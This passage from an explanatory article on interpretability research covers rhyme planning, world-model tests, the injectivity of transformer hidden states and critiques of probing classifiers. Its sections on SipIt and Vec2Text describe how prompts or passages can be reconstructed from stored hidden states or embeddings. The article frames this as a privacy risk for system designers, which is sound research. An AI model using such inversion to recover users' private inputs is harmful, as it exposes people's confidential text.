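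TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the discovery of planning as contrary to the conventional wisdom in some circles that these models are merely sophisticated autocomplete. One well-tested counterexample is enough to refute the strong version of that belief, but the Anthropic study was not designed to measure how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their copy of it lacked the right features. They also state that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

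*What's the plan?* (2026) suggests that planning varies a good deal between models. It compares Google's Gemma2 9B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, where there is no rhyme left to prepare. The corresponding feature in Llama isn't active at the line break, and interventions there don't steer Llama's rhyme. The two models are about the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference.

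Within one family of models, the ability to plan does seem to grow with size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. (Ameisen also co-wrote the Anthropic study.) The paper counts something as planning only if an internal representation causes a particular later word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. For example, a model might write "an" instead of "a" because features for "accountant" are already active. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. The largest was much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so these results may not hold for the biggest models.

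### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly answered "Austin". It could have associated Dallas directly with Austin, or first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital. The researchers found evidence that it did both at once.

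The researchers tested the two-step route by interfering with its parts. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Neither "Texas" nor "California" appears in the prompts or answers, so the intermediate step existed only in the hidden states.

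Another experiment bears more directly on Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and many of the same features were active in all three cases. They then replaced the features for smallness with heat-related features from an English prompt about the word "hot". In each language, the model responded with the opposite of "hot" in that language. This is hard to explain if the model tracks only which word forms occur together within a language. A defender of Bender and Koller could reply that a link between an English word and a Chinese one is still a link between two forms. No experiment of this kind can settle that objection, because it concerns what counts as "meaning", not what the model computes.

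### Good directions from an impossible map

Results like these encouraged the opposite overstatement, that a model that predicts well must contain a coherent model of the world its data came from. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi rides in Manhattan. They converted the rides into lists of directions over a street map with 4,580 intersections and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They trained some models on shortest routes, some on shortest routes for slightly altered street lengths, and some on random walks through the city.

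These models had learned the map, according to the tests that earlier researchers had used. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the hidden states over 90% of the time. But a test of legal moves can be very easy to pass. Vafa and his co-authors describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without any information about the board.

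They therefore tested more than the next move. Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and have the same destination. Any sequence of directions that is valid for one is valid for the other, so a model with a proper map should accept the same continuations for both. Vafa and colleagues scored how well the models did this, from 0 to 1. They also replaced some of the models' turns with random legal ones to see whether the models could still reach the destination.

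| Training routes | Legal next turn | Same corner, same continuations | Valid routes without detours | With a detour at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers also drew the street map that each model's directions implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers passing over other streets. When the researchers inserted errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so a few slips in otherwise correct directions would not explain the impossible streets.

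The shortest-route models did poorly partly because of their training. It taught them very little about legal but roundabout turns, and even a model that imitated its data perfectly would do badly after a detour. The continuation scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest route onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. The random-walk model handled detours well, which shows that transformers can learn much more of the map when the data cover more of it.

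Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they applied their tests to two models from the original Othello study. The model trained on 20 million random games did well and played almost perfectly after detours. The other, trained on only about 140,000 championship games, usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately after detours. The earlier tests had rated the two models as similar.

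The team also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about what could be added to them, and it scored 0.21 on this measure. (According to the paper's text, every model scored below 40% here, but its table lists Qwen 1.5 110B at 0.53.) All of these models are old, so we can learn little about current ones from the scores. The results do show, though, that solving a puzzle is weak evidence that a model represents it consistently.

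### Kepler without Newton

Some scientists hope that models trained to predict data will discover the laws behind it. In astronomy, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would also go from predicting orbits to learning the law of gravity. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match.

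They then trained the model a little further, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They reasoned that a model which already relied on Newton's law would need few examples to get the force right everywhere. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, m₁m₂/r². The team searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems it was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all wrong. For a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, the search found the correct law each time.

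This is good evidence that the model had not learned Newtonian mechanics. It doesn't show that next-token prediction can't lead there, because the failure may be due to details of the set-up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies one such detail, the way positions were turned into tokens. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a token. At the start of training, the embeddings of neighbouring bins are no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu's team found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it can't compute the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

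Liu and his co-authors replaced the tokens with plain coordinates. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet often crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. They fixed this by adding noise to the positions during training. The new model predicted orbits better than the versions with tokens, but Newton's law still didn't emerge. When the model was given the past 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. When it was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The researchers call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions.

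Their reply explains persuasively why the original model failed, but it doesn't quite show a model succeeding on the original test. The simulated systems were simpler, with the sun fixed in place and the same gravitational constant for every orbit. The evidence for Newtonian computation comes from probes, so it shows only that forces can be read from the hidden states. Nobody altered those forces in the hidden states to see whether the predicted orbit changed, as Li's team had done with Othello discs.

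### Many small rules

Vafa's 2025 paper cites a 2024 analysis by a researcher who writes as jylin04 and several colleagues, which concluded that Othello-GPT works out its internal board using a "bag of heuristics". One heuristic might be that if the last move was at one end of a row and the player's own disc is three squares along, then the two discs in between have changed colour. Each rule covers a small part of the board. With enough of them, the model gets nearly every position right, although it has no single general procedure for working out which discs to turn over.

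Other findings fit this account. When Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello models to output the whole board, the boards often contained errors, yet the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. The models had recovered enough of the board to identify the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer of the original Othello-GPT than the complete board did, and that this became more frequent towards the end. A shortcut may be enough to find legal moves at that stage, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But altering the internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with only 0.112 errors per position, so the model seems to use the board and the shortcuts together.

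Large language models do arithmetic in a similarly piecemeal way. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features to estimate the sum as about 92 and another to find its last digit, 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model describes carrying the one, as taught in school.

Whether a collection of local rules counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Li's interventions show that the model has a representation of the board, whatever rules produced it, and that this representation affects the moves. Vafa's tests show that a model can have a usable representation like this and still fail when a new task or an unusual situation requires the parts to fit together. Predicting whether a model will cope with a road closure therefore requires tests like Vafa's, even if a probe can locate the taxi accurately.

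### What the training score leaves open

The training software scores only the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, not how the network computed it. Training can therefore produce a network that tracks the board if doing so improves predictions, or one that uses a set of local rules if those do nearly as well on the training data.

Training scores a model on one token at a time, but it can still teach the model to prepare a word several tokens in advance. At the line break in the carrot couplet, the model only has to predict "His". But attention lets every later position use the hidden state at the line break. When training adjusts the weights to make a final word such as "rabbit" more probable, it also adjusts the weights that computed that earlier hidden state.

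Good output also doesn't show which computation produced it, as Liu's two models of the same orbits demonstrate. The result of training depends on the data, the size of the network, how much earlier input it can use and how the data are split into tokens. None of this can be inferred from the phrase "next-word prediction", so researchers have had to examine each model and each ability separately.

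As a result, researchers now ask narrower questions than whether a model understands or merely predicts. Vafa's teams test whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same situation, and measure what it carries over to a new task. Hanna and Ameisen measure how planning changes with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two findings that were easy to confuse in earlier discussions of planning. A hidden state is "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from states at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it with the hidden state from a poem with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme.

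## "Every prompt can be recovered from the model's answer"

Some readers mistook a theorem about hidden states for a claim about answers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. They also gave a method for recovering a prompt's text from hidden states. The title doesn't mention hidden states, so a reader can easily take it to mean that a model's answer reveals the prompt.

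That claim is false, as anyone with a chatbot can show. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, users of X posted ChatGPT screenshots as disproof. The blogger also makes the obvious objection that many prompts lead to the same answer, such as those that ask for a yes or no. The blogger mentions thousands of users posting screenshots but gives no source for the number, so it is unclear how common the misreading was.

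Screenshots like these show that different prompts can produce the same answer, but they don't contradict the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that different prompts can lead to the same continuation, though they call this "one-to-many" when it is many-to-one. They published the paper under the same title at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Hidden state, distribution and answer

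A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Adding 3 to a number is injective, but squaring isn't, because 2 and −2 both give 4. Each output of an injective function comes from only one input, so the output determines the input, and in this sense the function is invertible. *Injective and Invertible LLMs*, Mencattini and Nikolaou's slides for a talk about the paper, adds the qualification "on its image", meaning the outputs that the function actually produces. Most possible lists of numbers are not the hidden state of any prompt, so there is no prompt to recover from them.

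Whether a language model is injective therefore depends on what counts as its output. The slides list three candidates (hidden states, next-token distributions and sampled tokens) and specify that the proof concerns hidden states.

Suppose one user asks a chatbot "What colour is a cloudless sky at noon? Answer in one word." Another asks "Which colour is nearest the pole on the French flag? Answer in one word." Both get the answer "Blue". The two prompts end in the same words, but attention brings in information from the earlier words, so the hidden states at the last position differ.

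The next-token distributions will probably differ too. "Blue" may come first in both, with "Azure" second for the sky and "Red" second for the flag. In exact arithmetic, the full distribution would normally be enough to identify the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small (2019) computes 50,257 scores from a hidden state of 768 numbers, far more scores than are needed to solve for those numbers. Softmax discards only a constant added to every score.

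Most of the information disappears in decoding, which reduces 50,257 probabilities to one token. Greedy decoding gives "Blue" for both questions, so no calculation on that word alone can determine which question it answered.

### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

Some specialists had a better reason to find the theorem surprising, since many components of a transformer are not injective. The slides give the example of ReLU, an activation function that turns every negative number, such as −5 or −1, into 0. Normalization removes differences in overall scale, and attention takes weighted averages, which can be the same for different inputs. Researchers therefore often assumed that a model loses part of its input.

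But a function can merge some inputs and still keep a particular set apart. Squaring, for example, gives the same result for 2 and −2, but it is injective on the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A language model receives sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, up to a maximum length, rather than arbitrary lists of numbers, so it has only finitely many possible inputs.

The proof starts with two particular prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's weights θ as the variable. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last position. The squared distance between the two hidden states is

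h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and it is zero exactly when the prompts collide, meaning that they share a hidden state.

Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. This sum of powers can be infinite, as it is for the exponential function. The blogger wrongly says that the series always ends, which is true only of polynomials. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is any function built from real-analytic functions by adding, multiplying, dividing by something other than zero or feeding one into another. A transformer consists entirely of such functions if its activation function is a smooth one like GELU.

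A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a curve has no area. For example, x² − y is zero only along a parabola, and a point picked at random from a square has probability zero of lying on it.

We still need to show that h isn't zero everywhere. It is enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last hidden states. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, we can switch off the rest of the network, so that the last hidden state is the last token's embedding plus a list of numbers for its position, and choose these values so that the two states differ. If the prompts have the same length and last token, we can set an attention head so that the last position takes nearly all its information from the first position where they differ.

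Developers begin training with random weights, drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. The probability of drawing weights for which s and s′ collide is therefore zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and these zero probabilities add up to zero, so before training, with probability one, no two prompts collide.

Training then changes the weights in a way that is far from random, and it might seem able to steer them into a collision. One step of gradient descent replaces θ with

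φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss and η is the step size, between 0 and 1. The map φ can stretch and bend the space of weights. But its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it scales small volumes, is also real-analytic and not zero everywhere. Outside a set of measure zero, φ is therefore locally reversible, and it can't squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. After any finite number of steps the weights still have a continuous distribution, and again they avoid collisions with probability one. This holds however the developers choose the batch of training text for each step.

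An engineer can still produce a collision on purpose by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding. Swapping one token for the other then doesn't change any hidden state.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and Python code, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no such pair. These were the smallest distances in four of the models:

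| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

For a harder test, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added each vocabulary token in turn to each prompt, and compared the results. Gemma 3 1B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, which gives about 343 billion pairs. (The paper gives that figure for each model, but the same calculation for GPT-2 Small gives only about 12.6 billion.) They again found no collisions. The tests covered only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so they mainly show that ordinary prompts do not come close to colliding.

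The slides present the growing distances as a sign that the model amplifies small differences from layer to layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports similar growth in Llama 3 and Qwen models, but the distances stayed roughly stable across layers when adjusted for the overall size of the hidden states. The numbers in a hidden state tend to get larger in later layers, and the distances grow with them.

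Two hidden states can also be distinct but hard to tell apart. The theorem guarantees only that the distance between them isn't zero, so it could be 0.1 or a billionth of a billionth. To find out how close real models come to collisions, von Strauss measured the smallest distance between the hidden states of any two prompts in a large set, and how far the hidden state moves for each token that differs between two prompts. For the hardest pairs, the movement per token shrank considerably as prompts got longer. This may be partly an effect of the measure, since longer prompts can differ in more tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the smallest distance between states rises with prompt length at first and then levels off.

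Von Strauss also rounded the numbers that the models compute, including the hidden states. Developers use this rounding, called quantization, to save memory and time. With 8 bits per number, there were still no collisions among the sampled prompts. With 4 bits there were a few, mostly in the deeper layers, because some hidden states were close enough to round to the same values, even though there are far more possible 4-bit states than there were prompts in the sample.

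Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails to find something about the prompt in the last hidden state, this isn't because the information is missing. That follows from the theorem, but it implies little about what the model has computed. A state that identifies the whole prompt also determines whether the prompt's length is a prime number, but that is no reason to think the model has worked this out. The slides also argue that injectivity contradicts physicist Naftali Tishby's well-known theory that networks learn partly by compressing their input. In exact arithmetic, no information about the prompt is lost, but a network could still map many prompts to states so close together that a little noise would make them indistinguishable, which is compression for most practical purposes.

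### More prompts than hidden states

The theorem applies to real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but computers store weights and hidden states with limited precision. The theorem shows that the weights for which prompts collide form a set of measure zero. The weights a computer can represent form a finite set, which also has measure zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly rule out collisions in any model that runs on a computer. It does make them implausible, because there is no reason for the representable weights to fall in the set where prompts collide.

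The proof also doesn't cover models that use ReLU, which isn't real-analytic because it has a sharp corner at zero. The blogger goes too far in concluding that models with such components "will not be injective", because the lack of a proof isn't a counterexample. Von Strauss expects the same general picture to hold for ReLU but doesn't prove it. The training argument also leaves out common practices such as clipping large gradients and updating the weights in low precision. Von Strauss describes injectivity under these conditions as an open problem.

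Limited precision makes the number of possible hidden states finite. A hidden state of GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers. If each takes up 16 bits, the state has 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, so there are at most 2^12,288 different states. Each token in a prompt is one of 50,257, which takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.617 bits to specify. Since 12,288 / 15.617 ≈ 786.8, there are more possible prompts of 787 tokens than possible hidden states, and at least two of those prompts must share a state.

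GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens. At that length there are about 10^1,115 prompts for every possible state. The precision of the stored numbers makes a large difference:

| Bits per number | Bits in one hidden state | Prompt length at which collisions become unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 24,576 | 1,574 tokens |
| 16 | 12,288 | 787 tokens |
| 8 | 6,144 | 394 tokens |
| 4 | 3,072 | 197 tokens |

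With 32-bit numbers, the threshold is beyond GPT-2's maximum prompt length, so counting alone doesn't prove that any prompts collide. Newer models have larger hidden states but accept much longer prompts. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its threshold with 16-bit numbers is about 3,900 tokens, well below the roughly 128,000 it accepts.

The blogger suggests that the theorem shouldn't surprise anyone, because there are far more possible hidden states than prompts. This is true if hidden states are made of real numbers, but when they are stored as 16-bit numbers, there are more possible long prompts than hidden states.

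This doesn't contradict the theorem, and it matters little for ordinary text. Nearly all sequences of 787 random tokens are gibberish, and the unavoidable collisions could all be among them. English is much more predictable. If it carries 5 bits per token, say, then 1,024 tokens carry about 5,100 bits, which would fit easily into a hidden state of GPT-2 Small stored at 16 bits per number. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single list of numbers can hold a lot of text if someone optimizes it for that purpose. But the researchers constructed that list as an input, whereas the model computes a hidden state from a prompt.

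### Recovering a prompt with SipIt

Even when each hidden state belongs to only one prompt, that prompt still has to be found. GPT-2 has about 10^94 possible 20-token prompts, far too many to try one by one. SipIt, the recovery algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by using the hidden states at every position, not only the last.

In models of this kind, the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The first hidden state therefore depends on the first token alone. SipIt runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state to within a small tolerance. With the first token known, it tries candidates for the second, and so on to the end of the prompt. A prompt of 20 tokens needs at most 20 × 50,257 checks, or about a million. To reduce the number of checks, SipIt uses gradients to estimate how the token's embedding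 would have to change to bring the computed state closer to the observed one. It then tries nearby tokens first.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random sequences. They compared SipIt with a version that tries tokens without using gradients, and with HardPrompts, an earlier method that uses gradients to search for an effective prompt.

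| Method | Average time per prompt | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 28 seconds | 100% |
| Same search without gradients | 65 minutes | 100% |
| HardPrompts | 102 minutes | 0% |

SipIt's times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 seconds. The paper describes the algorithm as linear-time, meaning that the number of checks grows linearly with the length of the prompt. The computing time can grow faster, because each check involves attention to all the tokens recovered so far.

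The counting argument doesn't affect this method. At each position, SipIt has 12,288 bits to tell 50,257 tokens apart, which takes fewer than 16. But SipIt doesn't invert the function in the main theorem, which goes from the prompt to the last hidden state. Given only that state, SipIt can't proceed token by token, and Nikolaou and colleagues offer no fast alternative. So "hence invertible" refers both to an inverse that exists in principle for the last state and to a practical procedure that needs the hidden states at every position.

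An independent team has since confirmed the practical result. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts taken from a collection of web text. The code recovered every prompt exactly, taking 0.65 seconds per token.

They also built their own method, which first adjusts an embedding that need not belong to any token and then looks for the nearest real tokens, whereas SipIt tests actual tokens throughout the search. Their method took more than 25 times as long as SipIt. The standard version recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly, and this rose to 97.5% with more steps and a wider choice of candidates. Its mistakes were mostly in common function words, and it got the content words, which an eavesdropper would care about most, almost entirely right. The method can also detect its own failures without the original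 text, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch in the hidden states many orders of magnitude larger than a right one does.

Like SipIt's timings, these results come from GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards. The procedure should work on larger models too, but each check would take more computation.

### What stored hidden states give away

Some systems store or send hidden states without the text. A phone might run the first few layers of a model and send the results to a server that runs the rest, or a company might keep the hidden states of confidential documents to avoid processing them again. Słowikowski and Majewski point out that designers often treat this as privacy protection, since no readable text leaves the device.

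That assumption is unsafe if the stored data includes the hidden states at every token position. Anyone who has them, along with the model's weights and tokenizer, can recover the prompt, so deleting the text but keeping the hidden states doesn't delete the information. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that whoever stores them is handling user text. This is a sound rule for systems built on open models. Someone who stole hidden states from a company's secret model could not run SipIt without the model's weights, but the company could.

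The result also spread as a claim about embeddings in general. Kellogg (2025) wrote on Bluesky, in *your embeddings are not safe!*, that every prompt maps directly to its embedding and back. Many people use "embedding" to mean the single list of numbers that a search system stores to represent a whole passage, and SipIt doesn't work on these because it needs a separate hidden state for each token. There was already evidence that these embeddings leak text, however. Słowikowski and Majewski cite Vec2Text, a 2023 method that trains a second model to guess the passage and then revise the guess until its embedding matches the stored one. Such reconstructions are typically approximate. Kellogg's warning is therefore reasonable, but for search embeddings the support comes from work like Vec2Text, not from the theorem.

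The theorem does not show that anyone can recover a model's training data. Nikolaou and colleagues blur this point when they discuss Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data because nobody can trivially reconstruct training examples from them. The paper cites this as an opposing view from regulators and replies that user inputs remain fully recoverable when the model runs. But the commissioner was writing about weights and training text, while the theorem is about hidden states and prompts. Research on memorized books provides better evidence on the commissioner's claim, because it found that some texts can be extracted from the weights but most cannot.

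A chatbot's published answer doesn't include the model's hidden states. Feeding the answer back into the model doesn't recover them, because the new hidden states depend on the answer's text and not on the missing prompt. A reader can still guess the prompt, since a long answer often repeats much of the question. Nikolaou and colleagues cite methods that infer prompts from generated text. These methods often recover the prompt's meaning but not its exact wording.

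## "If it can be read from the hidden states, the model uses it"

The last hidden state of a prompt almost always identifies the whole prompt, so in principle it contains everything the text does. But the model doesn't necessarily use all of it, just as a tree doesn't use the record of old droughts in its rings. Researchers who could read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's hidden states often concluded that the model relied on it. Unlike the belief in a database, this was a mistake made by specialists, and other specialists corrected it.

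### How a probe can mislead

These conclusions rested on probes, the small classifiers that recovered the board in the Othello experiments. To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs the model on sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, and saves the hidden state at each word. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from that state alone, without changing the model's weights, and tests it on new sentences. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, traces such studies back to 2015 and writes that early work largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds.

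A probe's high accuracy can come from its own learning. Suppose a test text has 100 words. Ninety are words that each have only one possible part of speech, and the other ten are all "walk", eight times as a verb and twice as a noun. A probe that has memorized the most common label for each word gets 98 right without using any context, so its score is no evidence that the hidden states distinguish "they walk" from "a walk". If we instead give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so that "dog" is always a preposition and "walk" always a numeral, a probe that memorizes the labels gets all 100 right, even though they have nothing to do with grammar.

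Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this into a test. They call the random labelling a control task, and subtract a probe's accuracy on it from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity, which in the example is 98 − 100 = −2. They tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is not a transformer, with 45 parts of speech:

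| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the largest could learn random labels nearly as well as grammatical ones. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it learned the random rule slightly better than the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Ranking layers by selectivity can also give a different result from ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe was a little more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because that layer makes the word easier to identify.

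Control tasks have problems too. They assume that the hidden states don't help with predicting random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method uses prompts instead of a separate classifier and scored 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective method compared, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

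Researchers also disagree about how simple a probe should be. Some argue that the most complex probe best estimates how much information a hidden state contains. *Pareto Probing* (2020) replies that a complex probe may itself have learned the task, and recommends weighing accuracy against complexity. If a hidden state identifies the whole prompt, then a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any property of the text, as Hewitt and Liang also point out. A probe can more usefully measure how easily someone can read a property from the hidden states.

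### Readable but useless

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others saw the same number of ordinary pairs.

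A probe then predicted the tense of new sentences from each network's representations. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when tense had varied, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it could not have succeeded by memorizing verbs.

Much of the information about tense came from word embeddings trained earlier on other text. When the networks began with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, again about the same whether or not tense had been useful. Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task, judging whether two strings of the letters a and b begin with the same letter. They inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe detected it with accuracy well above chance.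 The probe was less accurate when the network was smaller, perhaps because a small network has less room for irrelevant information.

None of these networks was a transformer or a language model. They refute the general rule that a network uses whatever can be read from its hidden states, but they can't show how often a language model leaves a readable property unused.

### Removing a property

Making tense useless to a language model is hard, because tense nearly always helps to predict words. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed properties from the hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted words. They used BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

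To remove parts of speech, for example, they trained a linear probe, which picks out directions in the space of hidden states. They then removed those directions from the hidden states, so states that differed only along them became identical. They repeated this until a new linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%.

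| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property | Without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
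| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell where phrases start and end far better than chance, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed performance, though six properties are too few to establish much.

BERT scored so high in these tests because it could see the word it had to predict. Elazar's team also ran the experiment with the word hidden, as in BERT's own training. Accuracy then started at 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing phrase information from the middle layers had a larger effect. So the results show that BERT's last layer doesn't need phrase information when the word is visible, not that BERT ignores phrases altogether.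 With the word hidden, removing parts of speech mostly damaged the prediction of function words. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

Belinkov contrasts this with a 2018 study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who adjusted another language model's hidden states to make a probe better at telling singular from plural. The model then also did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, and the team concluded that probes can find features a model uses. Both teams can be right, since a model may use some readable properties and not others. Belinkov advises researchers to choose an experiment that fits their question, and to intervene on the hidden states if they want to know what the model uses.

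### Objections to removal

Removing one property from the hidden states can damage another, because the probe used to find the first may also rely on a correlated one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when the first property alone would give the probe perfect accuracy, and illustrates it with gender and profession.

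Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, one for profession and one for gender, and a model assigns professions by the sign of the first number, so it doesn't use gender. To remove gender from the hidden states, a researcher trains a probe to predict it. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, training can tilt the probe towards profession, because the tilt widens the gap between the genders. Say the probe learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Two people with the same profession have hidden states (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the probe's direction changes these to (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The first numbers now have opposite signs, so the model assigns the two people different professions. Its accuracy falls, and the researcher wrongly concludes that it had been using gender.

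Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran half of the BERT experiment and found a more basic problem. In two of their three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. This is understandable, because a hidden state in this version of BERT has only 768 numbers, and removing over 700 directions leaves very little to predict from. They compared the original method with two newer ones, mean projection and LEACE, which remove no more than one direction per label. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy without the property, then without the same number of random directions:

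| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
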